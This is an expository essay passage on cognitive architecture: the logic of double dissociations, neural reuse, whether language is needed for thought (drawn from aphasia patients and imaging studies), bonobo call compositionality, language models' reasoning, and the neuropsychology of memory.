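Annette Karmiloff-Smith, another developmental psychologist, thought that modules are largely a product of development. On her view, an infant's brain starts with slight biases, such as a tendency to look at face-like patterns. Circuits that happen to suit one kind of input handle more and more of it and gradually specialise. Reading fits this account well because it is a learned ability, yet a stroke can remove it alone.

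Her view also affects how to interpret disorders present from birth. An adult who has a stroke loses one mechanism from a complete set, whereas a child with a genetic disorder never had the usual set, and everything else developed around the difference. In *Commentary on Thomas*, a response to an article by Karmiloff-Smith and Michael Thomas, McClelland and Lupyan agree that researchers should not apply the logic of adult brain damage directly to children, but they think it is unreliable for adults too.

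### The argument from double dissociation

The following scores are invented. Suppose that healthy people score about 95 out of 100 on both tests.

| Patient | Recognising faces | Reading words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 90 |
| C | 95 | 60 |
| D | 10 | 30 |

Patients A and B form a double dissociation. The argument from their scores to separate mechanisms has these steps:

1. A recognises faces normally but reads badly, while B reads about normally but recognises faces badly.
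2. Before their injuries, both had the same arrangement of mechanisms as other people.
3. Brain damage can remove or weaken mechanisms but does not create new ones.
4. A has therefore probably lost something that reading needs more than face recognition does, and B the reverse.
5. The best explanation is that each task depends on at least one mechanism that the other does not use.

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) examines the assumptions behind this reasoning. The second step allows people to differ in how well a mechanism works, but not in which mechanisms they have. The third allows a patient to do a task in a new way with the mechanisms that survive. For example, a patient can relearn to read by naming one letter at a time without needing a new mechanism.

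Patient A alone would prove much less. Perhaps one mechanism serves both tasks, and reading demands more of it. Healthy people do both so well that the difference in difficulty shows up only after brain damage. The British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would explain by proposing a separate mechanism for rare words.

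Patient B seems to rule out the explanation that reading is merely harder, because someone who was bad at recognising faces should then be even worse at reading. But a single mechanism could still produce opposite results in two patients. Suppose patient C is better with faces than words, and patient D is better with words than faces. This could happen if face recognition withstood moderate damage and then collapsed, while reading declined steadily. C would have moderate damage and D severe damage.

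We can detect this by comparing the patients on each task. C, who has less damage than D, scores higher on both, as expected. A scores higher than B at recognising faces but lower at reading. This crossover could not happen if both tasks used one mechanism and more damage to it never improved a score.

A crossover still does not show that two abilities are completely separate. They may share most of their mechanisms, as reading and understanding speech probably do. Two tasks might even use the same two mechanisms in different proportions, so that damage to each mechanism mainly affects a different task. Sometimes the parts are not mechanisms in any useful sense. One patient may see normally 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and another may have the opposite problem, because they have damage to different places in one continuous map of the visual field.

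### Double dissociations without separate modules

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a neural network that had no separate module for either. He trained the network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Forward connections produced a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections refined it. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the loop and relied less on the forward connections. When Plaut removed 20% of the forward connections, the network became much worse at abstract words than concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the clean-up connections, it became worse at concrete words. Real patients show both patterns, but the network's results mean that these patterns alone don't prove that people have separate modules for concrete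 and abstract words.

It would still be right to conclude that the network has parts, because the forward and clean-up connections do different work. The double dissociation was a sign of that difference. But it would be a mistake to name each part after the words most affected by damage to it. This is a serious problem for a list of abilities, since the names on the list come from tasks and not from the work that mechanisms do.

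A network without even that division can produce double dissociations by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that double dissociations are "simply the expected tails of a standard bell curve". Davies describes a later study in which Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged 13,720 copies of it by removing a random 1% of the connections from each. In 126 copies, regular verbs kept at least 95% of their original accuracy while irregular verbs fell to 50% or less, and one copy had the reverse pattern.

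Two of these damaged networks picked at random would have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation, but someone who examined all the networks could find 126 such pairs. Neuropsychologists are closer to the person who examines them all, because they look for striking cases and publish them. In *Neural reuse*, Anderson (2010) adds that specific deficits are the exception after brain injury, and that even famous patients often have several problems at once.

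Davies replies that the argument was never meant to be a proof. It works like any other inference to the best explanation, and the evidence can favour two mechanisms without ruling out one. In terms of probability, where DD is the double dissociation:

P(two mechanisms | DD) ÷ P(one mechanism | DD) = [P(DD | two) ÷ P(DD | one)] × [P(two) ÷ P(one)]

Suppose a double dissociation is ten times as likely with two mechanisms as with one, but other evidence had already made one mechanism 20 times as likely as two. After the double dissociation is found, one mechanism is still twice as likely as two. If researchers search through enough patients, they will probably find a double dissociation whether there are two mechanisms or one. This selection moves the first ratio, which is ten in this example, towards 1, so the finding becomes weaker evidence for two mechanisms.

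Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting every patient in a series. They can also compare how common the two patterns are, because a ratio of 126 to 1 would suggest that both tasks rely on a single mechanism and one task is harder. It also helps to know where each patient's brain is damaged. When the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, he required the two patients to have damage in different places. Plunkett and Bandelow accept that this difference in location strengthens the case for separate mechanisms.

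Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to the question of what evidence is needed to infer separate processes. In a framework they had published in 1988, a double dissociation is not enough, even with a crossover. For example, people might vary in how far they attend to the whole of a shape instead of its details, and attending to the whole might help with faces but hinder reading. Patient A could have a lot of this tendency and patient B very little, so a single process would explain both patients' results.

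That explanation fails for patient D. D is worse than B at recognising faces, so D should be better at reading, but D is worse at both. Both scores rise from D to B, but from B to A one rises and the other falls. Kadlec and van Rooij explain that this pattern, called a reversed association, is enough to infer at least two processes. It doesn't identify them. One might be the tendency to attend to the whole and the other general alertness, in which case the pattern wouldn't be evidence for a face module. Chater concludes that each case has to be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence, which seems right.

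### Brain scans and neural reuse

Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Researchers usually scan people during a task and during a control task that leaves out the ability of interest, then subtract the control scan from the task scan. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues used such comparisons to identify the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Other researchers soon found that it also responds to cars and birds.

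Activity in a brain region during a task does not show that the task depends on that region. Someone who taps a foot while doing sums will have activity in motor areas, but could do the sums sitting still. To show that a region is necessary, researchers need evidence from damage or from stimulation that disrupts it. Evidence from damage can also mislead, because an injury may cut fibres that only pass through the region.

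The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart has argued that brain scans cannot decide between psychological theories. A theory with two mechanisms does not specify where they are, so no pattern of brain activity can contradict it. Davies answers that such theories do not by themselves predict the effects of brain damage either. In both cases, researchers have to add assumptions about how mechanisms relate to the brain, and they can test those assumptions too.

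Anderson used brain scans to argue against assigning one ability to each region. In 1,469 experiments from 11 domains, including language, memory, vision and reasoning, a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them. He proposes that evolution and development often reuse old circuits for new purposes. A region may always perform the same low-level operation, which he calls its "working", but contribute to many abilities, its "uses".

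If abilities largely share the same brain regions, they must differ in how they combine them, much as "tea" and "eat" arrange the same letters differently. Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), in *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, tested this by comparing the networks of regions that were active together in ten domains. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the networks of two domains overlapped by an average of 0.60 in their regions but only 0.09 in the connections between them. Random networks of the same size overlapped by 0.50 in regions and 0.14 in connections, so the real networks shared more regions and fewer connections than expected by chance.

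The size of the regions matters to this argument. Anderson and Penner-Wilger report an earlier study in which Anderson and Luiz Pessoa divided the brain into 78 large regions, and each region was active in nine domains on average. With a division into 1,054 small regions, those with enough data were active in an average of five. Some of that drop occurs because fewer experiments activated each small region, about 10 instead of 95. But large regions may also contain several specialised patches. Combining studies of different people can blur neighbouring patches, since no two brains line up exactly. *Individual Brain Charting*, a project whose latest data appeared in 2026, avoids this by scanning the same people during many tasks.

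Stimulation gives stronger evidence in at least one case. Some regions are active both when people sense which finger is which and when they think about numbers. Disrupting brain activity with magnetic pulses, or with electrodes placed directly on the brain, has impaired both abilities.

Reuse is compatible with double dissociations. If two abilities use many of the same regions but connect them differently, damage to one connection could impair one ability and spare the other. Anderson's evidence counts against each ability having its own place in the brain, but an ability could still have a specialised mechanism spread over shared regions.

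### Do the names of abilities match the brain?

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental entities and processes that a theory assumes to exist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the current dispute about these ontologies to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston. They pointed out that naming pictures, telling braille patterns apart and judging whether words rhyme can all activate the same brain regions. "Naming" and "rhyming" may therefore be poor categories for describing what the brain does. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has taken this idea further, saying on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 092 Russ Poldrack*) that many of the usual divisions of the mind are "almost certainly wrong".

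Poldrack and others propose deriving new categories from data. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tested a list of domains that the US National Institute of Mental Health drew up for psychiatric research. The list includes cognitive systems, social processes, responses to threat and reward, and sensorimotor systems. The researchers took 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, and used 37 of them to build their models. Their factor analysis grouped tasks with similar patterns of activity across the brain, so its factors do not describe differences between people.

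A model with eight factors derived from the data and a general factor fitted better than the official domains. It also did better on most measures when Quah and colleagues applied it to the maps they had held back. The sensorimotor tasks mostly fell on one factor, but the cognitive tasks spread over several, which suggests that "cognitive systems" is too broad a category.

The general factor here, which is distinct from *g*, mainly reflected activity in visual and motor regions, probably because most of the tasks had people respond to something they saw. The only two maps that did not load on it came from tasks in which people pressed a button when they heard a sound. The results of a data-driven method still depend on which tasks researchers have people do in the scanner.

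Researchers have more recently tried to go beyond averages and single comparisons. Quah, Madsen and colleagues (2025), in *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*, fitted similar models to scans of individual people and report patterns that recur. *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy* (2026) looks for relations between tasks through transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned from some tasks to another. Such methods can show that two tasks share something in the brain, but researchers still have to work out what the tasks share.

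Critics of the revisionists question whether abilities and brain regions should match. The neuroscientists Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez observed that the brain has no "tennis forehand area". A forehand requires sight, balance, timing and movement, and many regions contribute to it. Players still differ in how good their forehands are, and a coach can test and train the stroke. Abilities can therefore be real without matching brain regions, though the mismatch is a good reason not to treat a list of abilities as a list of the brain's parts.

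## Language and thought

The case for a separate mechanism is stronger for language than for most abilities, yet language is also the ability people most often equate with thinking. Many people experience their thoughts as an inner voice, and scholars have debated since antiquity whether complex thought takes place in words. The answer depends partly on what counts as language.

### What counts as language

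In the narrow sense, language is the ability to use a vocabulary and a grammar to turn forms into meanings and meanings into forms. The forms can be sounds, letters or signs. Someone who hears "the dog bit the man" uses vocabulary to identify a dog, a man and a bite, and grammar to work out who bit whom.

Speech is only one way of conveying language. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) point out that the two brain areas best known for language, Broca's and Wernicke's, actually deal with speech. Broca's area plans the movements that produce speech, Wernicke's area analyses speech sounds, and neither is sensitive to meaning. The stroke patient who understood written words but few spoken ones had lost part of her ability to perceive speech, but her language was intact.

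People can communicate without language, for example by holding up an empty glass to order another drink. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes a game played by S.T., a patient with global aphasia, which severely impairs both producing and understanding language. Two players each have a token on a grid of nine squares. Only the sender knows where both tokens should end up, and can tell the receiver only by moving a token. The pair succeeded 80% of the time when S.T. was the sender and 79% when S.T. was the receiver.

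Reasoning in words combines language with another ability. People often talk themselves through a difficult sum, but they could also write it in digits or draw it, so talking through it doesn't prove that the reasoning consists of words.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) make a related distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), it covers the language's sounds, the structure of its words and sentences, and the meanings of its words. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world. It draws on other abilities, including formal reasoning, reasoning about intentions and keeping track of a situation, according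 to *Large Language Models* (2023).

Suppose a friend says, "I left the ice cream in the car at noon and found it at five." Formal competence is enough to know who left what where. To realise that the ice cream melted, you also need to know something about heat, and to offer a cloth, you need to guess what your friend wants. Formal competence passes the logical test of separateness because we can specify it without mentioning reasoning, but functional competence fails, much as reading comprehension did, because it is partly made up of other abilities.

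### The language network

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of invented words. The network responds most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to invented words, which suggests that it handles both grammar and word meanings. It responds to spoken, written and signed language and is active when people speak or write.

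Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language network responds little when people do arithmetic, hold information in working memory, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs. Many of these tasks activate the multiple-demand network instead.

This evidence did not cover logic until Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned healthy adults during three kinds of reasoning. In one task, people saw a list of numbers change, such as 5 7 becoming 7 5 7, and had to find the rule. Finding a rule raised activity in the language network by only 0.26% compared with applying a known rule, whereas sentences raised it by 1.55% compared with invented words. Picking the odd one out from a set of geometric patterns had no reliable effect on the network.

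The third task used arguments in words, which the language network has to process, so Kean and colleagues compared easy arguments with hard ones of similar length. Both kinds start from the premise that a large block can't be yellow. An easy argument adds that the block is large and concludes that it isn't yellow. A hard one adds that the block is yellow and concludes that it isn't large. The language network responded strongly to both, but no more to the hard arguments than to the easy ones, even though people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. It seems to process the premises while other areas carry out the deduction. The multiple-demand network did not respond to the extra difficulty either, although it did respond to rule-finding and to the patterns. Deduction instead activated a different set of frontal and parietal areas, so "reasoning" may be more than one ability.

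This evidence has two limits. Subtracting the response to invented words from the response to sentences removes any region that responds equally to both, so the method could miss regions that language shares with other difficult tasks. Functional MRI can also miss brief activity, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge.

The language network does respond during some tasks without words. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* found that it responds when people judge pictures of events, but that patients who had lost most of the network could still do the task. Brain scans alone would have wrongly suggested that the task depends on the network.

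### Reasoning after the loss of grammar

The best-known of these patients is S.A., a retired police officer. An infection badly damaged the left side of his brain when he was 45. The British researcher Rosemary Varley and her colleagues have tested him for more than two decades. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues compared his language and arithmetic with those of two other men, P.R. and a former professor called S.O. who had been skilled at mathematics.

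| Test | Chance score | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken words to pictures (of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Understanding reversible spoken sentences (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Judging the grammar of written sentences (of 40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Addition (of 20) | – | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Division (of 20) | – | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Sums with brackets that affect the answer (of 64) | – | 45 | 52 | 43 |

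A reversible sentence is one like "the man killed the lion", which still makes sense with the man and the lion swapped. The men had to choose between pictures of the two events, and did no better than chance.

Arithmetic has reversible expressions too, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. S.A. solved all 40 subtractions of this kind, and the other two men solved 35 and 37. A bracketed expression resembles a clause inside a sentence. Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right will get 24 instead of 6. S.A. made only four such errors, and the others made fewer. The men could hardly have been turning these problems into sentences, because they could not understand sentences with the corresponding structure.

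They were probably not calculating in number words either. For numbers from 20 to 100, S.A. matched the spoken word to the right digits only 46% of the time. He was fluent with digits, which are symbols but not words.

Varley and colleagues leave open two explanations for how people with brain damage can calculate without working grammar. Language and arithmetic may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they may share one that the damage disconnected from language but not from arithmetic.

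The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. Adams recounts that S.A. took a test of identifying causes. Shown a car that had hit a tree, for example, he might have to choose between an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. On a standard test of arranging pictures into a story, he scored at the 84th percentile. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, a 2025 imaging study of native signers, objects that such tests must involve internal linguistic processes even though they contain no words. If so, S.A.'s strong performance is hard to explain.

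S.A. also took a test of theory of mind. The researchers showed him a pillbox with buttons inside and asked what someone else would think it contained. They first had to teach him the question by having him guess how many balls were in a bag while looking at a card marked "think", then count them while looking at a card marked "really". He made some mistakes on the test but scored well above chance. Another patient, M.R., got all five questions right. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006) describes a third patient, P.H., who did almost perfectly and also passed a wordless test of beliefs about other people's beliefs.

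Kean and colleagues tested S.A. again when he was 78. He found 19 of 25 number rules and completed 25 of 30 patterns, 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age. G.S., a 50-year-old man with aphasia after a stroke, found 39 of 40 rules, explaining some of them with drawings, and completed 26 patterns.

A double dissociation also requires people who have language but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues cite patients whose brain damage impaired their problem-solving but spared their language. They also cite genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, but this evidence is weaker because the minds of children with these conditions develop differently from the start.

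### What the patients may have kept

The search for striking cases matters less here than it did in the argument for separate mechanisms, because one person who reasons without language is enough to refute the claim that reasoning requires language. However, it is hard to establish that these patients had no language.

All three men in Varley's 2005 study still had some language. They did well at matching words to pictures, and S.O. could usually tell whether a written sentence was grammatical. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that people with this kind of aphasia may also keep some inner speech. On this view, people who can't produce meaningful language and fail even simple word-to-picture matching are better test cases, and they do reason badly. Zhang and Hinzen suggest that the speech of people with aphasia may reflect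 limits on processing more than a loss of grammatical knowledge.

Studies of larger groups also find a connection. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* reviews work by the neuropsychologist Juliana Baldo and colleagues, who found that stroke patients with worse comprehension and naming were also worse at sorting cards by an unstated rule and at completing patterns. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, a 2025 study, used silent videos to test how well 14 people with a degenerative disease that impairs language understood false beliefs. The best predictor of their scores was how well they could repeat sentences with complicated grammar.

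Kean and colleagues reply that language areas lie close to areas for other abilities, so a stroke often damages both. That explains the correlations well enough, and it applies at least as strongly to a degenerative disease, but it does not answer the point about words. The patients give very good evidence that adults can calculate, find rules and attribute beliefs without usable grammar. They give comparable evidence about vocabulary only for arithmetic, since S.A. had also lost much of his command of number words.

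### Language as a tool for building thoughts

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly for communication. They note, for instance, that languages tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies that language is not "for" anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them.

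The idea that language helps to create thought has a long history in psychology. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first use speech with other people, then talk aloud to themselves, and finally turn this talk into silent inner speech, which they use to direct their own thinking. Peter Carruthers argued that if the mind consists of specialised modules, something has to combine their outputs, and he proposed that sentences do this.

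The most famous evidence for this proposal comes from the rectangular room with one blue wall, where disoriented toddlers ignored the colour. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, suggested that adults succeed because they can form a phrase like "left of the blue wall". The phrase combines a spatial word with a colour word, and grammar can combine words from any domain. Children aged five to seven who used "left" and "right" in their own speech were also better at the task, whereas nonverbal IQ and vocabulary size made no difference.

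To test this in adults, Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had 16 students repeat a recording of newspaper articles word by word while doing a search task. The students watched someone hide a set of keys, turned around at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were. Like toddlers, they divided their guesses between the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite. Others who clapped back a complicated rhythm instead did not have this problem, although clapping was at least as demanding as repeating speech in a separate test of visual search. Further experiments showed that people who were repeating speech could still remember the colour and the shape but failed to combine them.

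Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the experiment and varied two things. The original instructions had told people only to notice something that would happen, so one group got a clear explanation and a practice trial. Another group pictured a block letter and answered questions about its corners, which is a spatial task. The table gives the average number of correct choices out of four. Someone who used only the shape of the room would average two.

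| Instructions and second task | Without second task | With second task |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, repeating speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Clear, repeating speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague, picturing letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

Repeating speech impaired people's performance somewhat when the instructions were vague, but hardly at all when people knew what to do. Picturing letters impaired it more than repeating speech did. In later experiments, neither task stopped adults from using the wall in a larger room. Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys have also combined the shape of a space with a landmark, though perhaps only after long training. Language may therefore be one way to combine the two kinds of information, but it can't be the only one.

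Similar experiments have tested other abilities. *Communicating without a functioning language system* (Willems, 2011) cites a finding that people do worse on a false-belief task while repeating speech. For such results, Kean and colleagues require that the control task be as difficult as the verbal task, that it be capable of disrupting something else, and that the verbal task do significantly more harm than the control. Even then, repeating syllables or words may mainly occupy the speech areas, not the language network.

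Exact number is a more promising case for the influence of language. The psychologist Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language whose number words amount to roughly "one, two, many", did badly at matching quantities above three. Michael Frank and colleagues later found that Pirahã speakers could exactly match larger sets when both sets were in view, but made more mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. This suggests that number words are a way to remember exact quantities. Digits can do the same, which may be why S.A. could calculate without relying on number words.

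### Learning an ability and using it

Someone might need language to acquire an ability but not to use it afterward. S.A. had spoken English for decades before his illness, so his scores are evidence only about using abilities, not acquiring them. Varley and colleagues accept that number words may be important when children learn about number, and *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* draws a similar conclusion about grammar and false beliefs.

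Some experiments suggest that words help with learning. Young children find it easier to see relations between objects when an adult labels the objects helpfully, for example by calling a bigger one "daddy" and a smaller one "baby". Teaching a word or symbol for "same" has helped children and other primates. But learning a concept through words doesn't show that a person then thinks in language, just as learning one from a picture doesn't show that they then think with their visual system.

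Other evidence suggests that language is not strictly necessary even for learning. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children*, a 2025 paper, cites studies in which great apes, baboons, grey parrots and infants who could not yet talk seemed to reason by elimination, for example by inferring that food hidden in one of two places must be in the second if it isn't in the first. The evidence on infants is mixed, since children as old as two and a half have failed some simple tests of this kind. Deaf children who grow up with little access to language can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Language probably makes many abilities easier to acquire, and may be the only practical way to acquire some, such as knowledge of distant history.

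### Bonobo calls

If thought can exist without language, we can also ask how much of language exists in other species. Many animals have calls with meanings. Humans also combine meanings, in two ways that linguists distinguish. In trivial compositionality, the meaning of the whole is the sum of its parts. For example, a Danish surgeon is Danish and a surgeon. In nontrivial compositionality, one part modifies the other. In "terrible surgeon", "terrible" describes the person's surgery, so a terrible surgeon may still be a good person.

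Earlier research had suggested that animals lack nontrivial compositionality. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked for it in wild bonobos using methods from distributional semantics, which infers an expression's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. According to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, they placed seven types of call on a map of meanings and checked where combinations of calls fell. Four combinations were compositional, three of them nontrivially. Bonobos use one combination, a peep followed by a whistle, in sensitive situations such as sex or displays of dominance.

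In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls*, Simon Townsend infers that our ancestors used compositionality extensively at least 7 million years ago, because humans and bonobos probably inherited it from a common ancestor. That is plausible, but the trait could also have evolved separately in humans and bonobos. The method is also limited because the contexts in which bonobos produce a call are not evidence of what other bonobos understand by it. Playing recorded combinations to bonobos and watching their reactions would test this more directly.

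By the narrow definition, bonobos have a small vocabulary and a few ways of combining its items. They have not shown the human ability to combine the combinations, building phrases from words and sentences from phrases without a fixed limit. Whether their calls count as a simple language depends on where we set the threshold, as with Simon's molecules.

### What language models add

In 2023, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence but uneven at functional competence. The gap has since narrowed considerably. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) used a modified version of the Wason selection task. In the classic version, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". The right choices are the vowel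 and the odd number, but many people pick the even number. In English, 19% of human answers were correct, compared with 85% for ChatGPT, 98% for Claude and 100% for Gemini.

ChatGPT's score fell to 45% in Russian, which suggests that its reasoning depended partly on the language of the problem. But Claude and Gemini answered every problem correctly in Russian, so not all language models have this dependence.

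The success of language models, which learn first from text, shows that text contains enough traces of human reasoning for a network to learn much of it, given a huge quantity of text and some feedback. It does not show that the network reasons in language, because the mechanism that produces an ability can differ from the source it was learned from. For example, someone who learned chess entirely from books would not necessarily think in English when choosing moves.

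Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they do some of their reasoning in words. That doesn't settle whether all of their reasoning is in words. S.A. could write down the intermediate steps of his calculations, which helped him keep track, but the written steps were only part of his reasoning.

In *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (Dolan, 2026), Kean similarly says that language and reasoning are separate in people, but that other systems may achieve similar abilities with a different internal organisation. Mahowald and colleagues had suggested that, to use language as people do, models might need a specialised mechanism for formal competence. High scores can't show whether a model has one, because a single mechanism for both language and reasoning could produce the same answers as two separate ones. To find out, researchers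 have to look inside the network and test whether they can disrupt its grammar without disrupting its logic.

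## Kinds of memory

Memory is the ability to keep information and use it later. Brain damage can remove some kinds of memory and leave others intact, although memory is often a single entry in lists of abilities. Psychologists commonly distinguish at least four kinds.

| Kind | What it is | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Holding and changing a small amount of information while using it | Hear 7, 2, 9, 4 and say them backwards |
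| Episodic memory | Memory of particular past events | Say where the examiner put your keys half an hour ago |
| Semantic memory | Memory of facts, including the meanings of words | Decide whether a pyramid goes better with a palm tree or a pine |
| Procedural memory | Skills acquired through practice | Trace a star seen only in a mirror, and improve from day to day |

"Short-term memory" usually means only the part of working memory that holds information, as when someone repeats digits in the order they heard them. Episodic and semantic memory together make up declarative memory. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) describes its contents as available to awareness and capable of being true or false. For example, you can be wrong about where your keys are. Skills differ because they can only be better or worse.

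### Skills without recollection

Much of the evidence for these distinctions began with one patient, H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his severe epilepsy by removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including about half of the hippocampus on each side and much of the cortex around it. In a talk summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2013), the psychologist Brenda Milner recalls that his IQ rose afterwards, perhaps because he had fewer seizures. But he forgot events as soon as his attention moved to something else.

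H.M. could still hold a little information in mind. He could repeat up to six digits at the first attempt, as he could before the operation. He never managed seven, even after hearing the same seven 25 times. Healthy people who could hear each string repeatedly eventually reached 20. Squire and Wixted interpret this to mean that six digits fit within immediate memory, while longer strings need lasting storage, which H.M. had lost.

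Milner also asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved at a normal rate over three days, but at the end he did not know he had ever tried the task. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues report that he kept the skill for a year (*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, 1993).

In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that such learning is not limited to movement. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment. Eight people with amnesia and six healthy people practised reading mirror-reversed words, three at a time, on three consecutive days. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually caused by alcoholism and a lack of vitamin B1. The patients became faster at reading words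 they had not seen before, and they still had the skill 13 weeks later. They improved less than the healthy people on repeated words, presumably because the healthy people also remembered the words.

Despite these results, skills may still depend on knowledge of facts. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received and used spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. Practice improved his control of his movements, but the examiner supplied the knowledge of what to do. Other patients show how much this knowledge matters. A man with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers and applied it as fast as healthy people, but he could not state the procedure or deal with exceptions to it.

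Different people can also use different kinds of memory for the same task. Squire and Wixted describe a test in which people had to learn the correct object in each of eight pairs. Healthy people memorised the answers in fewer than 80 trials. Patients with severe amnesia needed more than 1,000, but they eventually chose correctly over 90% of the time. When the researchers changed the format of the task, the patients' performance collapsed. The patients had acquired a habit, which the researchers could not have distinguished from knowledge by testing only in the original format.

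### A short span and normal learning

K.F. had nearly the opposite problem to H.M. He injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident at 17. In *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Warrington and Shallice (1969) read him strings of digits to repeat. He got all 20 single digits right, but only 12 of 20 pairs and one of 20 strings of four.

Warrington and Shallice then tested other explanations. K.F. could identify what he heard, because when he listened to one digit per second and tapped at a particular one, he caught all 20 targets. Difficulty in speaking was not the cause either, since he did no better when he could point to the digits on a card. He did better when he saw the digits instead of hearing them, repeating 19 of 20 pairs. His main difficulty therefore seemed to be retaining words he had heard.

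K.F.'s long-term memory was normal. He learned a list of ten words in seven readings, while healthy people took nine on average, and two months later he could still recall seven of them. Many psychologists in the 1960s thought that information had to pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. If that were true, K.F. should have been a very poor learner.

H.M. and K.F. form a double dissociation, but some psychologists still doubt that a separate short-term store exists. They think people hold words in mind by keeping their long-term knowledge of those words active. On that view, patients like K.F. must have slight trouble recognising or producing words, which their examiners missed. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine such patients. All nine named at least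 18 of 20 pictures, but they repeated only 24 of 60 strings of digits on average, compared with 55 for healthy people. A tenth patient, H.S., named only ten of the pictures but repeated 39 strings. H.S. did worse than the nine at naming but better than their average at repeating, which counts against a single mechanism for both tasks.

Majerus, Cowan and Oberauer replied in 2026 that there is no evidence yet that verbal short-term memory is independent of long-term verbal knowledge. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, answers that Bormann and colleagues never claimed that their patients don't use such knowledge. *The phonological store of working memory* poses a more serious challenge by noting that these patients perform much like healthy people who have to keep saying something aloud during the test. The patients may have lost the ability to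 rehearse words silently rather than a memory store. Either way, something that supports memory span can fail while single words are still processed normally.

### Events and facts

The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, point out that he offered it mainly for convenience and did not claim any strong belief that the mind has two separate systems.

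The best evidence for this came in 1997, when Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had both been damaged early in life. According to *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, they had great difficulty remembering specific events but had acquired normal levels of literacy and general knowledge. Researchers call this condition developmental amnesia.

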